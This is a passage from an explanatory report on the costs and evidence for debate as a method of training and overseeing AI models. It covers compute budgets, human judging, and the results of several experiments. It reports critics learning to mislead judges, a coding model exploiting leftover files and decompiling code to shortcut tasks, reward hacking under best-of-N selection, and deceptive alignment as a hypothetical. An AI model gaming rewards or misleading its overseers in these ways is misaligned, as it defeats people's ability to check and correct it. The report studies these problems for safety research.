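| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 times |

A few years ago, r was close to the value in the top row. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimates that until recently most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, it suggests about $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for the rest. InstructGPT dates from when this ratio was normal. At that ratio, a developer could have made reinforcement learning several times more expensive with hardly any effect on the total cost.

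Around September 2024, developers learned to make reinforcement learning much more effective by training models to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and developers could use the new techniques to match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

xAI said it used ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning on its Grok 4 model as on Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* describes this training as running "at pretraining scale". If that means pretraining and reinforcement learning used similar amounts of compute, r was about 0.5, but the phrase comes from a product launch and could cover a wide range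 of amounts.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has gone further. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that training after pretraining used more compute than pretraining itself. For the later Composer 2.5, *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the share of compute used for "additional training and RL" at 85%, but this is not a value for r because the additional training included more pretraining.

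Cursor's case also shows that r depends on whose budget is counted. Composer 2.5 began as Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Cursor did not pay for the original pretraining. If reinforcement learning made up 60 of the 85 percentage points, it would account for 60% of all the compute that went into the model, but 71% of the compute that Cursor itself used. Debate would therefore add proportionally more to the budget of a company that builds on someone else's base model than to that of a company that does its own pretraining.

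Research on how best to divide a budget gives somewhat lower shares for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) took models at different points in pretraining and spent the rest of a fixed budget on reinforcement learning. A small budget was best spent almost entirely on pretraining, because reinforcement learning could do little to improve a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. The model had only 20 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial chatbot, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

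The trend may not continue forever. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of training in which pretraining always receives the largest share of compute. The best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and then falls. Companies may also divide compute differently for commercial reasons. Cursor had a strong base model and a single kind of task to improve on, which makes heavy reinforcement learning more attractive.

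On this evidence, an r of about 0.3 to 0.5 seems reasonable for a developer that relies heavily on reasoning or coding ability, and a higher r for specialists such as Cursor. With an r of 0.3 to 0.5, training would cost 1.6 to 2 times as much if the developer ran all of its reinforcement learning as debate.

Reinforcement learning also takes up a larger share of the cost of training than of the compute, because it spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Most of the work that debate adds is text generation too. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5–20% of a chip's theoretical speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, each calculation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning accounts for 30% of the calculations, it then accounts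 for 46% of the cost.

A developer would run only a share, q, of its reinforcement learning as debate, which reduces the total again. Debate is unnecessary where an automatic check works well, and much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning has been on such tasks. xAI greatly expanded its verifiable training data for Grok 4. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for its predecessor. In one type of task, the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program, and the program's existing tests provided the reward.

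Even these tasks sometimes need closer supervision. Composer 2.5 used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like, and on another task it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both shortcuts with monitoring software. A developer might want a critic to look for such shortcuts, which would raise q, though monitoring may be cheaper.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, with considerable uncertainty because xAI's statements were vague. If half of that went on reinforcement learning and xAI had run a fifth of the reinforcement learning as debate, the extra cost at k = 3 would have been about $98 million. Running all the reinforcement learning as debate would have added $490 million.

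Those amounts are smaller relative to a company's whole research budget. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that companies use most of their research computing on work other than the final training of a released model. If the final run accounted for a fifth of the total, doubling its cost would raise the total by 20%. But a company new to debate would also have to pay for experiments to get it working, and those could cost more than the extra computing in the final run.

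### Can debate wait until after pretraining?

The formula assumes that a developer can pretrain a model as usual and use debate only during reinforcement learning. Daniel Kokotajlo questioned whether this would be safe in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), a forum post about alignment methods that build on existing machine learning.

Kokotajlo conjectured that the most capable AI would come from the best algorithms, trained on the best data towards the best objectives, and that any system lacking one of these would be much weaker. A developer who trained a model from scratch to win debates would give up the best data and objectives, so the model would be uncompetitive. It would be cheaper to build the strongest possible system first and then retrain it by debate. But the retraining could fail, because the system might already have acquired aims of its own and might behave well during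 retraining in order to keep them. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment.

Some commenters on the post thought a developer could avoid the dilemma by training a model on text alone, which would still produce a competitive system if the model could learn everything it needed from text. Kokotajlo accepted that the dilemma would not arise if predicting text produced systems that do not pursue goals, but doubted that it would produce such systems.

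Another commenter proposed training a system that acts together with one that answers questions about what the first knows. Each update would improve both, so the developer would have both systems at every stage. The commenter also expected this to work better than retraining afterwards, because a question-answerer trained later could not draw on everything the main training had taught and would be less capable than the system it was meant to help supervise.

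The commenter acknowledged that joint training adds little to the cost of training only if a model that can do both jobs needs to be just slightly larger than one that does the main job alone, and training can find such a model in just slightly more time. Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, would have been nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. The commenter thought it probably would, but said that only experiments could settle the matter.

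The mathematics experiment is relevant to this exchange, although Kenton and colleagues did not set out to test it. They started with a model that had already been pretrained and had learned to imitate good answers, and debate improved it without repeating those stages, so adding debate late is feasible in terms of cost. The experiment was also a small example of joint training, since the generator and critic were trained together. This took more than slightly longer, because the lower learning rate and the divided batches both slowed training. Two opponents may be harder to train together than a system and its question-answerer, which have no reason to work against each other.

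The experiment is much weaker evidence about hidden aims, because the generator's only bad aim came from an instruction in its prompt.

Kokotajlo later added that the worry had been somewhat excessive, since pretrained language models had turned out not to be very agentic or aware of their situation. That is reassuring if debate starts straight after pretraining, but less so if it comes at the end of a long period of reinforcement learning, which trains models to pursue goals over many steps and now uses a large part of the budget. Under the formula, debates need the same amount of compute whenever they take place, so a developer with this concern could mix them in from the start of reinforcement learning without using more compute.

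Kokotajlo also treated delay as a separate problem from cost, much as Leike does. A company that could afford to spend twice as much on training might still be unwilling to release its model months after its rivals.

### The cost of human judges

The estimates so far include no human labour, because an AI model did all the judging in the mathematics experiment. Irving and colleagues intended the judges to be people, and a developer who distrusts AI judges might want to use people instead.

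There seem to be no published timings that compare judging a training debate with choosing between two answers for RLHF. Reading a debate need not take longer. At 250 words a minute, an annotator reads two 400-word answers in a little over three minutes, and one 400-word answer with a 100-word critique in two minutes. But a debate judge has to work out whether the critic's objection is sound, which in the mathematics debates sometimes meant a page of algebra, while an annotator can often choose between two answers on a general impression.

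The number of judgements affects the cost of training more than the length of each one. In RLHF, a reward model scores most answers, so people don't have to read them. If people judged debates directly, they would have to read every one. As Hubinger inferred, the model would then have to learn much more from each example than self-play systems do in games like Go.

If a training run used a million debates and each took three minutes to judge, the judges would work for 50,000 hours, or about 25 person-years. At $50 an hour they would cost $2.5 million, roughly half a percent of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost. If each debate needed half an hour from a specialist who charged $200 an hour, the cost would be $100 million. A large company can therefore afford ordinary judging, and might be able to afford expert judging too. Delay is a greater difficulty, because the model's next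 update depends on the verdicts and thousands of expensive chips could stand idle while people read.

Companies also have sources of human feedback that cost them almost nothing. Cursor uses its customers' reactions as a reward and releases an improved version of its model several times a day. Customers provide this feedback by using the product, and they would have no reason to read a debate about the code they had received.

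The usual solution is to use a model in place of human judges. With Hubinger's predictor of human verdicts, debate would use human labour much as RLHF does. People would judge a sample of debates, and new ones from time to time, and the model would predict the verdicts for the rest.

Radhakrishnan tried training the judge on known answers instead. The debaters argued over reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. They could see the passage, but the judge could see only their arguments and marks showing which quotations were genuine. The debaters and the judge started as versions of Claude 2, Anthropic's leading model at the time. As the debaters practised, the judge learned to predict the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

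On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%. The first judge therefore improved by getting better at judging arguments, not by learning to guess the answers.

This method requires no human verdicts on debates, but somebody has to write questions with reliable answers. English teachers had written the reading questions. Radhakrishnan considered the shortage of tasks and data the main obstacle to further progress. The plan was to train the judge on many kinds of questions with known answers, then freeze it and let it supervise debates on a new kind. How much human work the method would save depends on whether the judge's skill carries over to the new questions.

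Kenton and colleagues avoided human labour altogether by using an existing model as the judge, without further training.

### How few human judgements could be enough?

Having a person judge a long piece of work may also cost too much. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas in legal documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But paying an expert to read a whole contract to produce a single reward would be far too expensive.

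A proof shows that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the work. Suppose that checking a contract properly takes 10,000 small judgements, such as whether a clause could be read in two ways. One model argues that the contract is sound and sets out every step of its reasoning. A second model, which wins if the contract is faulty, disputes one step, and a person judges that step. If every step is sound, no objection will hold up when the person checks it. At one minute per judgement, an expert would need about 167 hours to check everything, but only a few minutes to settle the dispute.

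In the simplest version of the theorem, human judgements are perfectly consistent. If the full reasoning takes T steps and S units of memory, there is a debate in which

- each honest debater does work proportional to T log T,
- the judge does work proportional to S log T, and
- the number of human judgements is constant.

The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the debaters and the judge. The 2018 theorem limited only the judge's work, so an honest debater might have needed exponentially long to make its case. Here an honest debater can win with little more work than the problem itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This kind of debate saves human time by using more machine time, and the extra machine time is not negligible. For 10,000 steps, the logarithm in base 2 is about 13, so the debaters might do roughly 13 times as much work as solving the problem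 directly would take, depending on constants that the theorem leaves open.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to people who sometimes give different answers to the same question. The judge can repeat the procedure and take the majority verdict. The number of judgements needed still does not depend on the length of the work.

The theory also gives developers a reason to pay for an opponent. Mathematicians have long known ways for a weak checker to verify the claims of a single powerful prover, but those methods need an exact definition of a correct answer. Their main theorems fail when correctness depends on a source the checker can only consult, such as human opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made checking efficient again in such cases by having two provers compete.

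The constant applies to each debate, so a million debates would still need at least a million human judgements if a person settled every one. Under the theorem, long tasks need no more human time than short ones, which is valuable when a model works for hours on a single problem. But the theorem does not reduce the number of debates a model needs in order to learn.

It also assumes that the debaters can predict how a person would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect them to have learned this from pretraining and from earlier debates. The work must also break down into written steps that a careful person could check one by one, given enough time. A contract may meet that condition, but an experienced researcher's sense that a project is worth pursuing may not. When the work doesn't meet it, the person has to go back to judging the whole argument.

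## How hard is debate to get working, and can a simpler version do the job?

These estimates assume that the training run works. When Kenton and colleagues first trained a critic, they set no limit on the length of its critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the judge tended to accept long ones. Soon the critic was winning on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed.

A critic that nearly always wins leaves the generator little to learn from. If the judge rejects every solution to a problem, a correct solution gets no more reward than a wrong one. Any small differences in reward may depend more on which solution is hard to criticize than on which is correct.

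### Keeping the critic short

Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalizing longer ones in proportion to the excess. The critic could still search for a mistake at length in private. The generator was about equally accurate under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game.

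Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. A hundred words were enough to object that a cubic equation would have only one real root, but they may not be enough to show that a long research plan depends on a badly designed experiment. A judge who never reads the full objection may then approve the plan. The fix that worked for mathematics could therefore fail on the fuzzy tasks for which developers would most want debate.

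Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained with current models will learn to fool the judge unless the developer restricts it. This is partly because the critic has the advantage of reading the solution before choosing its attack, while the generator has to write something that will survive any attack. They see some of this advantage as desirable because it forces the generator to be overwhelmingly convincing.

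Asking the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. The usual prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training. By the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack, because both received more reward whenever the judge ruled against the generator. Some of its objections identified steps the generator really had skipped. Others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The judge sometimes gave these quibbles a few of its eight votes but seldom a majority.

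A developer also needs a way to tell whether the two players are still learning. Their win rates may stay level because neither is improving or because both are improving equally fast. Kenton and colleagues checked by having each player face slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the generator for the first 40%, after which neither made consistent progress. They saw no clear sign of the players cycling through the same strategies, with each forgetting an old defence as the other stopped using the matching attack. Ordinary RLAIF doesn't need this check, because only one player is learning.

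Using several judges may not protect against a persuasive critic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested panels of three to seven AI judges, which either voted or discussed the case first, and no arrangement significantly improved the group's accuracy. When similar models discussed a case, a minority that started with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority that started with the wrong answer corrected it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, so a developer who tries this should at least use different models as judges.

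### Better answers despite worse verdicts

In the concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with theirs, the critic also learned to mislead the judge, but the generator kept improving. The experimenters used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, as both generator and critic, and trained it on the harder part of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model from Meta, in some runs and the Qwen model itself in others.

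The researchers tried two forms of debate. In the shorter one, a generator gave a solution and a critic critiqued it. In the longer one, the generator then replied to the critique and the critic answered the reply. The researchers compared both forms with training on the true answers and with a version in which the judge saw only the generator's side.

With the weak judge, both forms of debate produced a more accurate generator than the one-sided version did, but a less accurate one than training on the true answers did. With the stronger judge, the experimenters could not tell which method worked better, because that judge could already distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly. The experimenters ran each method only once, and they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the one-sided version.

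The weak judge's verdicts, meanwhile, got much worse. In the longer debates, their agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to use strong, emotive language to call every solution inadequate. In the longer debates, it also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The stronger judge's verdicts also got worse, but more slowly.

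A generator can still learn from a judge like this. If the judge accepts a correct solution with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, a correct solution earns a − b more on average, so training favours correct solutions as long as a is larger than b. The following invented figures show the effect when 80 of every 100 solutions are correct.

| | Accepts correct solutions (a) | Accepts wrong solutions (b) | Correct verdicts | Advantage of a correct solution (a − b) |
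|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 40% | 84% | 0.50 |
| After the critic learns to mislead | 30% | 5% | 43% | 0.25 |

The judge in the second row is wrong more than half the time, but the generator still does better by being right. The danger is that a and b become equal, which is roughly what happens if the critic wins every debate. Kenton and colleagues also saw training work despite judge errors, in a run with their weakened judge where they told the critic to mislead. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge believed them, yet the generator's accuracy improved about as much as usual.

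The experimenters blamed two features of the game. The critic gained only by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, so it had no incentive to admit when a solution was right. The critic also had the last word. They suggested penalizing the critic heavily whenever the generator can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides write final statements at the same time. They did not know whether such repairs would make the game sound or whether each would only expose another weakness. Testing them on a small model is cheap, since a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

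In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, the weakened judge stayed reliable for longer when the generator could reply, which is consistent with the point about the last word.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to the easier problems in the Qwen experiment, most of which the model could already solve and judge before training. The Qwen experimenters also limited each piece of the model's writing, including its private reasoning, to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and adjusted all of the model's weights. Their problems were also harder, so both their generator and their critic still had a lot to learn from them.

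This explains why debate had little room to help when the judge was strong. It explains the spurious critiques less convincingly, since Kenton and colleagues saw much the same behaviour on hard problems until they imposed a word limit. A limit of 768 tokens allows about 575 words, nearly four times their highest limit, and in the longer debates the critic could write that much twice. Critique length may therefore have mattered as much as problem difficulty. A run on hard problems with long critiques failed, but no one seems to have published a run on easy problems with short ones.

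### A more elaborate game that did not train

Some theorists have tried to improve the rules of debate. One weakness of the original game is that a dishonest debater can make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which breaks a false claim into many parts without either side being able to find the flaw. The opponent knows that at least one part must be wrong but cannot show which.

Prover-estimator debate is meant to prevent it. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one to examine further, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a trusted judge to check. Suppose the prover argues that a character in a story left home because of illness. It splits this into the claims that the character was ill and that the illness was the reason for leaving, and the estimator gives them probabilities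 of 0.9 and 0.4. If the passage clearly supports the second claim, the prover should pick that one, because the prover is rewarded for exposing the estimator's mistakes. The estimator only has to give honest probabilities, not locate a hidden flaw.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models to play this game on questions about long reading passages, with stronger commercial models checking the final claims. They penalised the estimator by the squared difference between its probability p and the truth y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

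penalty = (y − p)²

An estimate of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false, while an estimate of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every training round and used reinforcement learning to update the prover every fifth round.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities stayed close to 0.5. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and it behaved almost as it had before training. Its smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better than the first, which had one billion. The largest took four days and 200 gigabytes of memory to complete 120 rounds.

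Guan and Hou conclude that models cannot learn from the theory's incentives by ordinary reinforcement learning, and that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their evidence is too weak to support the second claim. They update the prover once every five rounds, so a run of 100 rounds contains only 20 updates, which may be too few to change the prover's behaviour in any game. They also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. If the prover cannot yet split a claim sensibly, the results do not really test whether the game rewards honesty.

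The experiment shows how many parts have to work before models can learn anything from this kind of debate. Guan and Hou recommend making the final checks reliable first, then training the estimator by itself, and only then training the two players together, with the prover learning slowly. Each stage would add engineering work that RLAIF does not require.

### Does the critic need training?

Much of the difficulty comes from training the critic. A developer could instead prompt an existing model to criticise each solution, without training it further. The judge would still see an objection, and the developer would have to keep training stable for only one model.

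In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for evidence on whether this would be enough. Its researchers imitated training with best-of-N, a method that generates many attempts and selects the one that scores highest. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, so trying different setups is much cheaper than with reinforcement learning. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as generator and critic, and a smaller open model as the main judge. The 28 questions covered programming, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles.

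For each question, the generator wrote 50 solutions, the critic wrote 50 critiques of every solution, and the judge scored every pair of solution and critique. The researchers imitated an untrained critic by picking one critique at random, and a trained critic by drawing ten critiques of the solution and using the one that lowered its score most. They imitated a trained generator by drawing several solutions and keeping the one with the best score after criticism.

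If N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), and n of them are drawn with replacement, the chance of selecting the solution with rank k is

P(k) = (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The top solution out of 50 has a 2% chance of being picked in a single draw and an 18% chance in ten draws. Raising the number of draws, n, makes the generator better at producing solutions the judge rates highly, and the researchers could raise n separately for the critic.

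Without a critic, selecting harder on the programming questions made the generator win more often but answer correctly less often, a small-scale example of reward hacking. Adding the untrained critic removed this effect on programming and reduced it on proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques then barely changed accuracy further on any of the three kinds of question. Letting the generator reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

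The averages hide differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, a stronger critic did help, because it was more likely to find an input on which the program failed. On another question, where even the strongest critic could not find such an input, selecting harder made the results worse.

One example shows that a critique can be convincing without being correct. A program was supposed to calculate how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a star with N arms of length M, starting at the centre. It used the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gives the right answer for the example in the question but not in general. A weak critique tested two arms of length one, wrongly calculated that the answer should be 6, and found that the formula agreed. The judge leaned slightly towards the program. A stronger critique tested the same case and also miscalculated,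 getting 4. It declared the formula broken, and the judge rejected the program completely.

The formula is wrong in that case, but the correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to the first end, one step back, and on average three more to reach the other end. The second critic reached the right verdict through incorrect arithmetic. The judge had to answer in one word without any reasoning, so it had little chance of detecting the error.

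A follow-up comment on the Arcadia work suggests that extra critiques help mainly through averaging. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, while searching for the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions when the generator could reply. The average is steadier than a single score, and a developer can get ordinary critiques without training anything.

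Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that training the critic alongside the generator is essential. When they trained a generator against frozen critics, it performed about the same as or worse than one trained with RLAIF. They tested this only in preliminary experiments and give no figures.

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the critic than best-of-N, which can select only from what a model already writes. A trick that appears in one solution in 10,000 has at most a 1 in 500 chance of being among 20 draws. Reinforcement learning can make the same trick a habit across questions, as happened when the RLAIF generator learned to imitate the judge's voice in nearly all its answers. A fixed critic may therefore cope well with the solutions a model writes today but badly with those it writes after thousands of updates that train it to get past that critic. Arcadia Alignment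 acknowledges that its method cannot detect such habits.

The critics also started from different instructions. Arcadia's prompt forbade the critic to concede. Kenton and colleagues' usual prompt asked the critic to be honest and impartial, and training made it adversarial. Some of what their critic learned may therefore have been a willingness to attack, which Arcadia got through its prompt. But Arcadia's critic could not reason privately before writing. It often listed several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. Selecting among such critiques may therefore give little evidence of what a trained critic with time to think could do.

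The judges differed too, but this probably matters less. When Arcadia's researchers let the judge reason about the programming questions and sampled it eight times, as Kenton and colleagues did, their conclusion about the critic stayed the same. They call their findings on the value of a stronger critic inconclusive, because the estimates become noisier where a stronger critic would have the most effect.

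A related training experiment supports Kenton and colleagues. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic chooses what to check in a generator's output, for instance by proposing a test for a program, and an outside validator determines whether the program fails. When the critic was fixed, its tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and the generator learned to avoid detection by simplifying or shortening its programs without fixing the bugs. The share of programs correct on the first attempt levelled off at 92.1%, compared with 93.3% when the critic was trained too. The difference is small, but the generator's evasions are what one would expect from long training against an opponent that never changes. Because of the validator, the critic could not win by rhetoric, so training it carried less risk than training a critic in debate.

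In a much simpler setting, another cheap substitute did nearly as well as debate. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* revisits the 2018 experiment in which a judge identifies a picture from a few pixels. The judge sees four of 36 squares, which a debater or its opponent chooses. With a fixed judge, a lone debater's answers became less accurate as it got better at choosing persuasive squares, while accuracy under debate stayed level. But debate never beat choosing squares at random and pooling the judge's opinions by more than 2.9%. The opponent seemed to help mainly by preventing the debater from exploiting the judge, and hardly at all by revealing things the judge could not otherwise have learned. When the experimenters trained the judge as well, debate did no better than a lone debater.

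Judging these pictures is very different from judging text, and a judge of essays cannot look at random pieces of the truth. Still, both this experiment and the follow-up to Arcadia's suggest that a developer should compare debate with an RLAIF system that costs the same and averages many opinions. Otherwise, the developer may credit the argument with some improvement that comes from more consistent judging.

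### One critique from a better critic

A fixed critic can help only if it has knowledge that the judge lacks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when this is the case. They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles, with the stronger model in each pair as generator and critic and the weaker one as judge. They did not train any of the models for the experiment. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and they compared this setup with a one-sided format in which the generator defended its own answer.

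They measured the judge with a score called macro-F1. For solutions that are really correct, the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

with TP, FP and FN defined as for the Matthews correlation coefficient. The same calculation for wrong solutions gives a second score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts everything, 60% of its verdicts are right, but its scores are 0.75 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. The measure penalises a judge for agreeing with everybody, which is a common fault when only one side speaks.

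| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge checked the work, one-sided format | Judge checked the work, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
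| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover only cases in which the judge reached the right verdict. The changes for the bottom two pairs are too small to distinguish from chance. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the first pair's gain to 7.3 points, so the exact sizes of the gains are less reliable than the finding about which pairs gained. The plain share of correct verdicts also rose by 8 to 11 points in the three pairs that gained, so that finding does not depend on the unusual measure.

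Debate helped in pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. In all five pairs, the critic could check solutions better than it could write them, and the debater could solve more problems than the judge, so neither of these advantages was enough to make debate help.

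The judge also had to use the critique properly. In the three successful pairs, it nearly always worked through the disputed point itself. In the other two, it did so less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise each side's claims instead. A trained critic could learn to manipulate a judge like that.

Most of the improvement came from judges in the successful pairs accepting fewer wrong solutions. Their acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they didn't reject noticeably more correct ones. This helps training more than accepting more correct solutions would, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the generator to repeat it.

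Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairs, judges who read only that statement agreed with judges who read the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Having more text to read does not alone explain the benefit. On programming, a second independent defender of a solution did not make up for the lack of a critic.

Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest that before using debate to supply rewards, developers measure whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Five critic-judge pairs are too few to establish a rule, and both models in each pair came from the same company, so they may have shared blind spots. But the check is cheap, and a developer who skips it could pay for a critic that the judge cannot use. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models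 Do Not* shows how much can depend on the choice of judge. With the same debates, OpenAI's GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance.

### The part that companies may leave out

These results make the simple version attractive to developers. A fixed critic that writes one critique needs no training, so every sample can go towards improving the generator. If a critique costs as much as a solution, as assumed earlier, generating the text would cost twice as much as under RLAIF, compared with three times as much for full debate. The developer would have no second learner to stabilise and might not have to cut the learning rate. It could also add such a critic to its existing grading system without deciding to adopt debate.

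Using a fixed critic would also leave out the part of debate that the safety argument depends on, which is training the critic to win. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together amount to a more careful fixed judge. If Kenton and colleagues are right that strong training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, the generator will eventually learn what this combination misses. A trained critic is rewarded for finding those flaws first. Kenton and colleagues write in their blog post that debate gives an accurate signal, even in theory, only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. A critic that is free to agree, as in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, has no incentive to do so.

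A company comparing a prompted critic with a trained one could easily miss the advantage of training. In a short trial, the prompted critic may catch most of the mistakes that a trained one would, because the generator has not yet learned to evade it. The advantage of training the critic should appear later, as it did in the mathematics experiment, where the benefit of debate grew during training. On a fuzzy task, the company would have no answer key to show when the prompted critic had stopped working, and the rewards would still look good.

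The case for the full method would be much stronger if someone trained the same generator against both kinds of critic, with the same judge and word limit, and kept training well past the point where RLAIF starts to fail. Nobody seems to have published that comparison in full. For now, a company that uses only the cheap part of the method can cite Arcadia's results and Elasky's. The evidence that it also needs the expensive part is mainly Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials and a 1.2-percentage-point difference on code.

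## Does a debate-trained model cost more to run?

Debate adds nothing directly to the cost of answering a customer, because Kenton and colleagues use the critic and the judge only during training.

Hubinger made the same point about the more elaborate game with cross-examination. After training, a developer could just ask the first debater for its position. If honest and helpful answers are not the best way to win the game, that position costs the same to produce but is less trustworthy.

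The finished model does not have to be larger either. Kenton and colleagues trained one set of weights to play both roles, so the result is the same size as the original model and costs the same per token it writes. A developer would pay more per token only if learning both roles required a bigger model, as Irving and colleagues feared. If it does not, the cost of an answer depends on its length.

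### Do the answers get longer?

A debate-trained model may give longer answers. Kenton and colleagues told the generator that an opponent would search its solution for any error or omission, and that the judge might be less capable and would rely entirely on its explanation. They did not apply the word limits to the solution. A generator in that position may do better by spelling out every step and answering objections in advance.

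Nobody seems to have published a comparison of answer lengths under debate and other training methods. Kenton and colleagues report the length of the judge's assessments but not of the solutions.

Their transcripts show habits that would add length. In one debate, the generator had to find the values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. It found both values, substituted each back in, and then went through a special case that its own equation had already ruled out. In another, it solved an exponent problem, checked the result, and solved the problem again by a second method.

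But extra material gives the critic more to attack. In the logarithm problem, the critic called the passage about the special case contradictory. The judge rejected that objection, but if such objections sometimes succeeded, the generator would learn to leave out the extra material.

RLAIF also produces padding. In the RLAIF solution to the typing puzzle, roughly half of the text came after the generator reached its answer of 128, and most of that half was imagined approval from the critic and the judge. If debate removes this habit, a debate-trained model's answers could be shorter than those of a model trained by RLAIF. A handful of transcripts cannot show which effect is larger.

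The generator also reasons privately before it writes, and those tokens may cost more than the visible answer. Training against a critic might teach the generator to look for objections to its own answer while reasoning. That would lengthen the reasoning, but could be worth paying for if it helped the model catch mistakes.

Prover-verifier games give some reason to expect shorter answers. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model for correctness alone, its solutions grew to the maximum length the experiment allowed, and accuracy then dropped sharply. By contrast, the solutions rewritten by Kim and Lee's translator generally became shorter and more structured during training.

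Kim and Lee's method does cost more to run, however, because the system writes every solution twice, first in the solver's words and then as a translation. If the translation is half as long as the original, each answer costs 1.5 times as much to write. The translator would need little extra memory, because Kim and Lee trained it and the solver as small adjustments to the same base model.

If a model's answers grew too long, its developer could penalise length, as Kenton and colleagues did for critiques. That might make the answers less accurate, since accuracy seems to have fallen when they made an RLAIF generator write in short numbered steps.

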